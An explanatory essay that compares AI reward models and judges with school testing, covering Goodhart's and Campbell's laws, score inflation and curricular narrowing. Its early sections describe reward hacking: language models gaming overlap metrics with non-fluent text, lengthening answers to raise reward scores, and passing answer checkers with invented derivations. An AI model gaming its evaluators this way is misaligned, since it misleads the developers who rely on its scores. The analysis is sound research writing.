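# Learned evaluators that steer the systems they grade

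## What it means for an evaluator to steer the learners it grades

A learned evaluator is a model that scores work. AI developers use such models to rate chatbots' answers, and testing companies use them to mark essays. The score often goes back to the person or AI model that produced the work and affects what they produce next. School testing has affected people in the same way for decades, and the same four terms describe both cases. The learner is the person or AI model whose work is scored and who changes in response. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score, such as a printed test, a human marker or another model. The target is the knowledge or quality that the score should represent. Steering is the use of scores to change the learner through training, feedback, rewards or sanctions.

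Suppose the evaluator is a reading test with forty questions on six passages, and the score is the number of right answers. The target is how well a child reads texts of many kinds. Nobody can observe that directly, and forty questions can only sample it. The sample works well enough as long as the child's skill on those questions resembles their skill on all the others the test could have asked. A teacher who knows the style of the questions and needs the score to go up can raise it by teaching either reading or that style.

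### Thermometers and thermostats

A thermometer only measures a room's temperature. A thermostat may contain the same sensor, but it uses the reading to switch a heater on or off, so an error in the reading changes the temperature of the room. If a lamp warms the sensor, for example, the heater stays off and the room gets cold while the dial shows twenty degrees.

Researchers use evaluation metrics to monitor language models and reward models to train them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that both do the same job: they take in text and output a number for its quality. Yet the two research communities rarely cite each other, with citations between the fields making up fewer than 10% of the total. BLEU and ROUGE, which count the overlap in wording between a machine's text and a human reference, had well-known flaws as metrics. Gehrmann recounts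 that when researchers used such overlap scores to train early systems, the models began to produce non-fluent text that scored very well.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans makes a related point about the loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training. If the forecasting method is already fixed, a new loss function only changes how forecasts rank. In machine learning the loss also trains the forecaster, so a new loss changes what the model learns. Gans gives the example of a developer who makes one kind of error count for more. Training usually also includes controls that pull predictions towards the middle. Together, the weighting and the controls can make the model give nearly the same number to high-risk and low-risk cases, and adjusting the cutoff later can't restore the distinction.

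In schools, tests steer teachers and pupils through their consequences. A test is high-stakes when something people care about depends on the result, such as a pupil's graduation, a teacher's pay or a school's survival. Its questions can be the same as those on a low-stakes test. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost their value once the scores became the goal. His example was an experiment in Texarkana around 1970, in which private contractors earned money according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

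Training makes a language model's high-scoring outputs more probable, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to pass. Schools and AI training therefore have a similar feedback loop, but they need not involve similar motives. Because language models have no salary to protect, an argument that depends on teachers' fear of sanctions needs separate support before it can be applied to them.

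### How a model gets a score and learns from it

Developers usually build a reward model from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one a mark. As Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes the standard recipe, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developers then take a language model and give it an output that produces a single number, r, for any answer. They fit that number with the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

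P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a hundred points to every answer's score would not change any prediction. The score therefore has no natural zero, which will matter for the definition of drift.

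Another kind of evaluator is a judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to score answers, often after writing a critique. It can score one answer alone or pick the better of two. Developers may also give it a rubric, a list of specific criteria such as "names the drug interaction" or "cites the right statute", and add up the results. For mathematics and programming, a simple checker can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these evaluators share a weakness, because each compresses a complex goal into a much simpler signal. For example, a checker that looks only at final answers gives full marks both to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with an invented derivation.

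The commonest way to steer a model with such scores is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is then

average score − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over answers the trained model gives, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. Maximizing the average score minus β times the divergence has an exact solution, which Gans calls an exponential tilting. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's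 starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. If one answer scores two points more than another, its odds against the other grow about sevenfold when β is 1 and about 22,000-fold when β is 0.2. The multiplier is the same whether the two points came from a correct argument or from a confident tone.

Best-of-n selection is simpler. The model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the model's parameters, as Wu notes, so strictly speaking it steers the output and not the model. Developers also train the model on the winning answers, which does steer the model.

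### Three kinds of loop

In the simplest feedback loop, the evaluator stays fixed while the learner adapts. For example, a developer freezes a reward model and trains another model against it for thousands of steps, or a state gives tests with nearly the same design every spring. Because the evaluator's errors don't change, the learner has time to find them.

Developers can also retrain the evaluator on the learner's recent work. They collect new comparisons of the model's current answers, update the reward model and continue, much as a testing agency rewrites its questions after seeing how pupils have learned to answer the old ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that this often fails to close the gaps in the evaluator, and that evaluator and learner settle into shared blind spots. They offer this as part of a hypothesis about reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a training score.

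Finally, one model can be both the evaluator and the learner. In the self-rewarding methods that Wu surveys, a language model criticises its own outputs and then learns from the criticism. If the model misunderstands something when writing, it may well misunderstand it when grading too, and new training changes both its writing and its grading at once.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Nearly every discussion of such loops cites two sentences from the 1970s. One is Campbell's, about public statistics, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes in the original wording. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on that indicator become, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. Campbell is making two separate claims, that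 the indicator stops being informative and that the activity it measures gets worse. The first can happen without the second, as when a school's scores become meaningless but its teaching stays as good as it was.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Central banks had begun to guide policy by the quantity of money, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest relationship to national income. Those relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. In Britain the relationship for broad money failed within a couple of years, while the one for narrow money held. An oil shock and a property crash made some breakdown likely anyway, but they do not easily explain why the chosen measures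 fared worst. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is neither man's. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in 1997, and Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, note that the subject was examination performance. ("Target" there means the number to hit, whereas here it means the thing behind the number.)

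Campbell's law and Goodhart's law don't amount to much of a theory, and neither includes a mechanism. Under Campbell's law, more use of an indicator brings more corruption, but the law doesn't specify a rate or a threshold, or explain why some indicators hold up better than others. Goodhart's law describes the collapse of a correlation, but not whether the thing people wanted got worse, stayed the same or improved more slowly than the number.

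Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which a score and its target can diverge, and these often occur together. In the regressional kind, the score equals the target plus noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the work into a range where the old relationship between score and target no longer holds. In the causal kind, someone changes the score without changing the target, as when a teacher alters the marks. In the adversarial kind, another party exploits the score for its own goals. In one story, which may be a legend, colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people began farming cobras to collect the money.

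How much damage follows depends on the details, as simple arithmetic shows for the regressional kind. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus noise, and the two vary independently among a model's answers, with normal distributions and the same spread. If we keep the highest-scoring of sixteen answers, its score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, while its quality is on average 1.25 above, so half of the apparent gain is luck. Choosing from more answers still improves quality, by half as much as it raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, rates the regressional case as the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score accordingly.

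*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum, score equals goal plus discrepancy, for different distributions of the discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies produce only a weak version of the law. If very large discrepancies are common enough to follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal, so selecting harder does harm. Goodhart's sentence covers both cases equally well, which is a good reason not to rely on it for predictions.

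### What counts as drift

Drift is a growing gap between score and target while the score steers the learner. Write S for the learner's average score and T for the average level of the target, in common units, at the start (0) and at a later time (1):

drift = (S₁ − S₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" for a single answer as the true objective minus the score. Drift is the score minus the true objective, averaged over the learner's work and tracked over time. Reward-model scores have no fixed zero, but this doesn't affect the change in drift, because a constant added to every score cancels out. Putting the score and the true objective in common units remains a problem. Researchers often express the change in each in standard deviations of the starting group, but this convention can mislead if the two measures spread people or answers differently.

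The invented figures below show four learners whose scores all rise by ten points.

| Case | Score | Target | Gap at start and end | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 50 to 60 | 50 to 60 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator biased from the start | 55 to 65 | 50 to 60 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| Drift with some improvement | 50 to 60 | 50 to 54 | 0, 6 | 6 |
| Drift with decline | 50 to 60 | 50 to 47 | 0, 13 | 13 |

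A learner can improve even as its score drifts from the target, the quality the score is meant to measure. If the target rises by four points and the score by ten, testing researchers call the extra six points score inflation. When the target falls while the score rises, AI researchers call it overoptimization, meaning that training has gone past the point at which quality stops rising with the score.

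Bias that is present from the start is different from drift, although it often leads to drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may come to treat length as a sign of quality. If the learner's answers keep their usual length, the average error stays constant and there is no drift. Once training favours longer answers because they score higher, length grows without a matching growth in quality, and the gap between score and quality widens.

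Random measurement error has a different effect. A child who sleeps badly or guesses three questions right gets a score a few points away from their true level. Across a large group such errors roughly cancel, and a second sitting produces new ones, so they make a single score unreliable without raising the average. Selection complicates this because the top scorer may have won by luck, as the best-of-sixteen example shows. If the luck was specific to one scoring, scoring the same work again will reveal it. But a fixed reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so rescoring doesn't reveal its errors. Those errors may look random across many texts, but each one is repeatable, and training can reinforce whatever feature of the text produced it.

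Each of the four learners in the table gained ten points, so the score column alone cannot distinguish them. That requires an audit measure, which is a second measure of the same target that was not used to steer the learner.

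## Score inflation: test gains that other tests do not confirm

In schools, the audit measure is usually a second test of the same subject that teachers have not prepared pupils for. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both tests. If scores rise only on the test that carries consequences, some of the gain is probably specific to that test. Researchers have made such comparisons since around 1990, and the high-stakes scores have usually risen faster. It is harder to tell how much of the difference is score inflation.

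### A test as a sample

Testing researchers call an entire subject, such as third-grade mathematics, a domain. A test samples the domain much as a pollster interviews a thousand voters to estimate how millions will vote. The poll no longer gives a reliable estimate if a campaign learns who the thousand are and canvasses only them.

Suppose a domain contains 400 skills and the test covers the same 40 every year. A pupil has mastered half of all the skills, including 20 of the 40 tested, so the score of 50% is accurate. A teacher then drills the tested skills until the pupil knows 36 of them, and the score rises to 90%. The pupil still knows 180 of the 360 untested skills, for a total of 216 out of 400, or 54%. The score has risen by 40 points and mastery by 4, so 36 points of the gain are inflation.

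The pupil did learn sixteen new skills. If the teacher had picked sixteen at random from everything the pupil didn't know, only one or two of them would have been on the test. The score would then have risen by about 4 points, as much as mastery did. Because the teacher drilled tested skills instead, the same amount of learning raised the score ten times as much.

The testing researcher Daniel Koretz has written that mastery of the tested sample is "of no interest" unless it supports a conclusion about the whole domain. But the economist Brian Jacob argues in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* that adding fractions and reading line graphs are useful skills even if a pupil's overall gain doesn't carry over to other exams. They can both be right, because Koretz is concerned with what parents and governments can learn from a score, and Jacob with whether the lessons were worth having.

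Drilling may also teach pupils a narrower skill than its name suggests. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Lorrie Shepard, another testing researcher, describes a third-grade question that showed three ice cream cones and told pupils to circle one-third of them. The district's practice materials had the same task with three umbrellas. According to Shepard, many pupils who have practised only this version can't circle two-thirds of nine Popsicle sticks. Shepard also cites a randomised experiment in which pupils learned to convert Roman numerals to Arabic ones, or the reverse. Those tested in the direction they had not practised scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

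### A district that retook its old test

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues compared two tests in a large, poor urban school district, which they agreed not to name. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until the spring of 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

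The district reported its results as grade equivalents, in which 4.3 is the typical score of a pupil in the third month of fourth grade. Third-graders took the tests in spring, when the national median was 3.7. The table gives the median school's result.

| Year and test | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, old test | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, new test | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, new test | 4.3 | 3.1 |
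| 1990, old test again | 3.83 | 3.4 |

Maths scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests. Part of the drop came from the new test's more recent and harder norms, the national results that define a typical score. By 1990 the scores had recovered, and from the district's reports pupils appeared to be doing as well as in 1986. But on the old test, with the same norms as before, the median school had lost about four months.

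To compare the two tests' 1990 results, the researchers converted the old test's scores to norms from about the same time as the new test's. The median school then scored 3.7 on the old test, exactly the national median, and 4.3 on the new one, six months ahead of it. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, including one that scored more than three years lower. Only five scored higher on the old test, by three months at most.

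About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so the comparison uses the same children. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on the new test and 16 percentile points lower on the old one.

To check whether pupils had stopped trying on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave a smaller group, of 133 to 136 pupils depending on the subject, a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind. Pupils took it a few weeks after the official test, and it had no consequences. If they had stopped trying, or if teachers had taught them the exact questions on the official version, scores should have fallen. The results in every subject stayed within one month of grade equivalent or two percentile points of the official results.

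Practice on the official test could have raised scores on the parallel form and hidden the fact that pupils were trying less hard, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate these effects. But the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly in all three subjects. The simpler explanation is that the pupils' preparation carried over to new questions in the same style, but much less to another publisher's test.

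The old test might also have covered different mathematics. The researchers therefore wrote another test that matched the content of the current one but used open-ended questions and some multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Because such questions are harder for everybody, the team also gave both tests in two other districts, where the current test was not a high-stakes exam, and used the results to put the scores on a common scale. On that scale, pupils in the original district still scored seven months, or 15 percentile points, lower in maths on the new test.

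The reading results are less clear. Reading scores also fell by about four months on the old test between 1986 and 1990, and pupils did three months worse on the specially written test than on the district's own. But after the researchers matched the norms, the median school did very slightly better on the old test than on the current one. Reading scores on the current test had risen by only one month in three years, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated.

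A fall on the old test could also mean that children in 1990 knew less than children in 1986. Worse teaching might explain that, but changes in who attended the schools don't, because the share of minority pupils barely changed on average. The comparisons between tests in 1990 don't depend on what happened in earlier years, and they are the stronger evidence for maths.

### Texas and Chicago

A single district might be unusual. For whole states, researchers mostly use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils. The results have no consequences for pupils or teachers, and trained outsiders usually give the test. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than a test that every pupil takes in full.

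In the 1990s Texas reported such large gains on its own test that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, in standard deviations. For scale, third-graders in small classes in Tennessee scored about 0.25 standard deviations higher in reading than those in large classes.

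Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the Texas test, depending on racial or ethnic group. On NAEP, a national test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the rest of the country. If the NAEP gains represent the real improvement, roughly 60% to 70% of the gain on the state test was inflation.

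In fourth-grade maths, by contrast, Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than the national increase. Their gains on the state test were even larger, though the years of data available for the two tests only partly overlap.

The two tests also showed opposite trends in racial gaps. The gap between white and black pupils grew slightly on NAEP but shrank on the state test, until it was about half as large as on NAEP. The Texas test may have been too easy for the strongest pupils, which would have narrowed the gap artificially. But that would also have limited gains on the state test, so it can't explain why they were larger than the gains on NAEP.

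Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The schools' averages on these tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. But the correlation between the schools' averages on the state maths test and on the researchers' own maths test was 0.02. For individual pupils it was 0.46. A pupil's state score was therefore still informative, but a school's average was almost useless for predicting how the school would do on another test. One would expect this if some schools had inflated their scores much more than others. However, the 20 schools came from one part of the state, and the researchers warn against generalising from them.

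The report can be consistent with earlier work from the same research organisation, RAND, that had praised Texas's gains on NAEP, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that the two seemed to contradict each other. Texas did improve faster than the country on NAEP in fourth-grade maths, and its own test exaggerated its progress.

In 1996, Chicago began requiring pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial test, or attend summer school and possibly repeat the year. The city also put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Jacob's Education Next article compares the scores with those predicted from earlier trends and changes in the pupil population. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction and reading scores about 0.2 above. Other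 large Midwestern cities without such a policy had no comparable rise.

Chicago's pupils also took a state test that had become relatively unimportant to their schools. Their scores on it rose over the decade by about as much as their scores on the Iowa test. In third and sixth grade, however, the state scores were already rising before the new policy and did not rise faster afterwards. The total gains over the decade suggest that the learning was real, but the lack of a faster rise after 1996 suggests that the policy raised the high-stakes scores and little else. Jacob accepts neither conclusion, because the tests differed in content and their scores had followed different trends even before the policy.

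On the Iowa test, pupils' success rate rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. The test gave heavy weight to number concepts and computation, and Jacob suspects that teachers concentrated on them, partly because they seemed easier to teach. Fewer pupils left answers blank, but extra guessing could explain only a small part of the gains. Reading scores rose by about 5 points on every type of question, so there is no sign that teachers focused on particular types in reading.

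### State tests and the national assessment today

Most of this evidence is more than twenty years old, and American testing has changed a great deal since. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) gives the best recent estimate. They collected 628 cases between 2009 and 2024 in which a state's own test and NAEP measured change over the same two years in the same grade and subject. They left out the pandemic period from 2019 to 2022 and cases where the state had changed its test or pass marks.

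On average, the state trend was about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the NAEP trend over two years. Earlier estimates, for selected states in the 1990s and early 2000s, were around 0.08. A gap of 0.05 would be hard to notice in any one school. But if a state kept the same test for ten years and the gap kept growing at that rate, it would reach a quarter of a standard deviation.

Even a small gap between state tests and NAEP can reverse the apparent direction of change. Since 2015, scores have risen by an average of 0.029 every two years on state tests but fallen by 0.018 on NAEP. The gap in those years was larger in reading and language arts, at about 0.06, than in maths, where it was 0.026 in fourth grade and 0.041 in eighth. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, the gap was larger in maths.

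State tests are still useful, though. States where scores rise faster on one test tend to see faster rises on the other. At first, reardon and colleagues estimated the correlation between the true trends at only 0.45 to 0.58, because they assumed that states link one year's scores to the next without error. But states use new questions each year and rely on a limited set of repeated questions to keep the scale constant, and a different set would give a slightly different trend. When the researchers allowed for plausible errors of this kind, their estimates rose to between 0.74 and 0.83.

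The average gap and the correlation measure different things. If every state's test overstated progress by exactly 0.05, the correlation would be perfect, and the ranking of states by improvement would be right even though every reported gain was too high. With correlations of around 0.8, state trends are quite informative about real differences between states, but they also reflect influences that don't affect NAEP.

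### Other reasons for a gap between two tests

A comparison of tests measures drift only if the second test follows the target. Let A stand for the average score on the audit test, and let Δ mean the change over time. Then, with S for the high-stakes score and T for the target as before:

ΔS − ΔA = (ΔS − ΔT) + (ΔT − ΔA)

The first bracket is drift, and the second is the audit test's error. The comparison overstates drift if the target rises by more than the audit score, and understates it if the target rises by less.

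A state test can show larger gains than NAEP without anybody teaching to the test, because the two tests cover different content. Suppose only half of NAEP's questions concern skills in a state's curriculum. Teachers improve their teaching of the whole curriculum, and pupils' mastery of it rises by 10 percentage points. The state score rises by 10 points, but the NAEP score rises by only 5 if pupils find the other half of the questions as hard as before. This 5-point gap is not inflation if the score is meant to represent mastery of the state's curriculum, but the state test does overstate the improvement if the score is meant to represent mathematics in general. Researchers therefore have to say what a score should represent before they can say how inflated it is.

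Few states publish enough detail to separate these possibilities. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, tried to do so for Texas by comparing individual questions on the state test and NAEP. Differences in the skills and formats on the two tests explained why fourth-graders had improved more on the state test, but not why eighth-graders had. For the recent national figures, reardon and colleagues say that the gap is consistent both with inflation and with state tests more closely matching what schools teach, but they do not estimate how much of the 0.05 gap comes from each.

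Robert Linn, who worked on the 1991 study, warned that "divergence of trends does not prove that NAEP is right." For example, Klein and colleagues note evidence that Texas was leaving more pupils with disabilities out of testing while the rest of the country was leaving out fewer. That could have inflated even the state's modest NAEP gains. If so, the comparison understates the problem with the state's own test. Ho and Polikoff (2025) write in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that using tests for accountability places "a considerable burden" on those who look for evidence that the scores are valid.

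Effort is another possible source of error. Children have little reason to work hard on NAEP, which may lower their scores. But if low effort lowers scores by the same number of points every year, the trend will still be right. Klein and colleagues relied on this argument in Texas. The argument is weaker when a policy has just changed how seriously pupils take tests. In Chicago, pupils almost certainly began to try harder on the Iowa test after 1996, and they may have tried less on the state test once it no longer mattered. The two sets of scores could then have moved apart even if the tests had been identical. Low effort is a weaker explanation in the 1991 study, where pupils did just as well on a version of the current test that didn't count.

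### Stakes or security?

The best-known early evidence of inflation came in 1987, when John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, reported that every state was scoring above the national average on commercial elementary-school tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average. Many researchers have since cited it as evidence that high stakes inflate scores.

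Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that others have misread Cannell's findings and that lax security, not high stakes, inflated the scores. By today's definitions, almost all of Cannell's tests were low-stakes, because no law attached consequences to the results. School districts bought the tests, gave them to their own pupils, and could look at the questions beforehand or reuse the same version for years. South Carolina, for example, sealed the booklets for its graduation exam and sent outside supervisors, but Cannell reported inflated scores on a different test, which teachers could read in advance. In Phelps's view, administrators cheated to avoid embarrassment because nothing stopped them.

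Phelps is right that Cannell's data can't show that formal sanctions cause inflation, but the data also give little support to the alternative explanation, lax test security. In a regression covering 20 states, Phelps found that states with a high-stakes test had somewhat less inflation on the commercial tests, but the result was not significant at the 5% level. Tighter security was associated with slightly more inflation, the opposite of what the security explanation predicts, and this effect was not significant either. Phelps admits that this was a poor test of the security explanation, because states could choose which of their tests to describe in the security survey.

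The regression also has little bearing on whether stakes inflate the scores they apply to. It tests whether a high-stakes test in a state is associated with inflation on a different, low-stakes test. Its strongest finding, that inflation is greater in low-achieving states, is partly a product of the method. Phelps calculates inflation by subtracting a state's NAEP advantage from its commercial score, then uses the NAEP result to predict the difference. A state with a high NAEP score will therefore tend to have low "inflation" unless its commercial score is higher by the same amount.

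The objections to the 1991 study are more serious. Koretz and colleagues named neither the district nor the tests, which is a real weakness because nobody can repeat the work or compare the questions. They presented the findings as preliminary, and they wrote that people in the district perceived the testing as high-stakes but not what the consequences were. Phelps asks why anyone should expect two publishers' tests to give the same results, especially after four years in which the curriculum may have changed. The specially written test partly addresses this objection, since it matched the current test's content and the researchers calibrated it in other districts.

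Phelps also argues that the parallel-form result counts against the study. If the official test had real consequences, pupils should have tried harder on it than on a version that didn't count, yet the scores were the same. But the pressure may have fallen mainly on the teachers. They could have spent the year on lessons designed to raise official scores, and their eight- and nine-year-old pupils could still have put the same effort into both versions.

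Finally, Phelps cites research on commercial coaching for the SAT, the American college admission test, to argue that preparation has little effect. A 1990 review of 21 published comparisons found average gains of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal part and 0.16 on the maths part. These gains are small for a family paying for a course, but both are larger than the national gap of 0.05 every two years, and a teacher has a whole school year to prepare a class.

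Stakes and weak security can also work together, since stakes give people a reason to raise scores and weak security makes cheating easier. But scores can inflate without cheating or a leaked test. Texas wrote new questions every year and scored the answers centrally, but one year's test looked much like the next, and schools could prepare from the published questions. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and there were documented cases of cheating, so the Texas case doesn't rule out Phelps's explanation. Still, rotating the questions, one of the remedies Cannell recommended, was not enough to keep gains on the state test in line with gains on NAEP.

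### Gains that other tests do confirm

Accountability can produce learning even when scores are inflated. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every American state to test pupils annually and to impose sanctions on schools that repeatedly missed their targets. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) relies entirely on NAEP data, so preparation for state tests should have had little direct effect on its results.

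Dee and Jacob used states that already had similar systems as a comparison group, because the law changed less for them. They projected each group's earlier trend forward and checked whether scores in the states that were new to accountability rose further above their projection than scores in the comparison group did. This helps separate the law's effect from national events, such as a recession or new teaching standards, if those events affected both groups similarly.

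By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by an estimated 7.2 points on the NAEP scale, or 0.23 standard deviations. Both weak and strong pupils improved, and scores rose in every area of maths that NAEP reports, including algebra and geometry. Drilling on a few kinds of question is unlikely to explain gains that broad. The estimated gain in eighth-grade maths was 0.10 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The researchers found no consistent effect on fourth-grade reading and no sign that science had suffered. For science, they could rule out effects larger than about 0.1 standard deviations.

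These results do not measure how much state scores rose for the same pupils, so they can't be used to calculate an inflation rate. They do show that at least part of the response to high-stakes testing was real. Dee and Jacob also describe earlier research by Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, who found that NAEP scores grew faster in states that attached consequences to school results, and that merely publishing the results had no significant effect. The pressure that gives schools a reason to inflate scores may therefore also lead some of them to teach more.

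The gains were clearest in fourth-grade maths, which was also the only comparison where Texas had outpaced the country on NAEP in the 1990s. Jacob explained the weaker effects on reading in Chicago by arguing that reading depends more on families and other influences outside school. If so, schools under pressure have more room to produce real gains in maths than in reading.

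## Narrowing: effort moves to what is scored

Narrowing is a shift of effort or ability towards whatever counts for the score, at the expense of whatever doesn't. A school that needs higher maths scores can have its teachers work longer or teach better, but it can also take an hour from history, or spend maths lessons on the kinds of fraction question that come up on the test every spring. Narrowing often causes score inflation, but it is a separate problem because it can happen even when every score is accurate.

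The worry is older than Campbell's law. In 1951 E. F. Lindquist, one of the developers of standardised achievement tests, warned that widespread use of a test would weaken the relationship between the test and the goals behind it. The behaviour that the test measures, Lindquist wrote, "tends in itself to become the real objective of instruction". In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz (2015) points out that Lindquist gave this warning when very little depended on test scores.

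### How teachers can raise a score

In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) classified the ways schools prepare for a test. The table adapts their scheme to a maths test.

| What teachers do | Example | Effect on pupils' maths |
|---|---|---|
| Teach for longer | An extra lesson each week | Improves |
| Work harder | More careful marking | Improves |
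| Teach better | A clearer explanation of ratios | Improves |
| Reallocate between subjects | Maths in place of history | Improves, but history suffers |
| Reallocate within maths | Fractions in place of statistics | Depends on what they drop |
| Coach | Tricks for multiple-choice questions | Little or none |
| Cheat | Altered answer sheets | None |

Reallocation within a subject is the hardest case to judge. Koretz treats both a test and its target as mixtures of many elements of performance. An element's test weight is how strongly it affects the score, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Because a test has room for few questions, many elements that matter have a test weight of zero. Teachers who reallocate move lesson time towards elements with high test weights. This is an improvement if those elements also matter more than the ones they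 replace, but otherwise it inflates the score.

Reallocation can make a total misleading even though pupils have honestly earned every mark, and coaching can make the individual marks misleading too. Koretz cites a test-preparation book for the Massachusetts exam that advised pupils to memorise common Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5. A pupil who recognises the numbers can give the third side of a triangle without understanding the theorem. Coaching can occasionally make a score more accurate, for instance when the test format is so strange that pupils would otherwise do worse than they should.

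Shifting effort from history to maths doesn't bias the maths score. A second maths test would confirm the gain, so comparing maths tests, which reveals score inflation, cannot detect this kind of narrowing. That requires measuring history as well.

Cheating raises scores without improving what they are meant to measure. Ho and Polikoff report that researchers who looked for unusual patterns in Chicago's test scores estimated that about 5% of teachers had probably cheated, and that 11 teachers in Atlanta were convicted of racketeering after a cheating scandal.

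### What schools cut

The No Child Left Behind Act punished schools for poor results in reading and maths, but not in other subjects. *Rational responses to high stakes testing* (Berliner, 2011) reports a survey of almost 500 school districts on how primary schools had changed their timetables. The table gives average minutes a week before and after the law.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
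| English language arts | 378 | 520 |
| Maths | 264 | 352 |
| Social studies | 239 | 164 |
| Science | 226 | 152 |
| Art and music | 154 | 100 |
| Physical education | 115 | 75 |

The figures for English and maths come only from districts that reported spending more time on those subjects, and the figures for other subjects show how much time districts cut to make room. The average change across all districts must therefore have been smaller, although Berliner sometimes writes as if these were national averages. Still, a one-third cut in science is large for the districts that made it.

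The cut in science time may not have done the expected harm. Dee and Jacob found no sign in the NAEP results that science had suffered. Perhaps too few districts cut science for the loss to show in a national sample, or perhaps extra reading practice helped children with science questions. Measuring what pupils lost requires a test of the neglected subject, because minutes on a timetable measure only effort.

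Narrowing also affects how teachers teach. *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (Au, 2007) combined 49 qualitative studies of American schools and coded the changes each reported. In 34 of them, teachers or schools cut back what they taught, usually in untested subjects. In 24, teachers broke knowledge into isolated pieces that suited the test, and in 32 they relied more on lecturing and direct instruction. One Massachusetts teacher compared the resulting writing lessons to "paint-by-numbers".

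A sizeable minority of studies reported opposite effects. Fourteen found that teachers had added content, though seven of those also reported cuts. Ten found that teachers connected ideas more, and six found more pupil-led work. Changes in content, structure and teaching style tended to occur together. Of the 28 studies that reported all three, 21 described less content, more fragmented material and more lecturing, while six described the opposite on all three.

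Some of this expansion is itself narrowing. Au gives the example of social studies teachers who added writing practice because their state tested writing but not social studies, so the extra material served another subject's test. Au says that most cases of expansion are additions of this sort, either literacy skills or other test-specific content. In other cases the added skill was valuable in its own right. New York's history exam required pupils to write an essay based on historical documents, and some teachers responded by teaching pupils to read sources critically.

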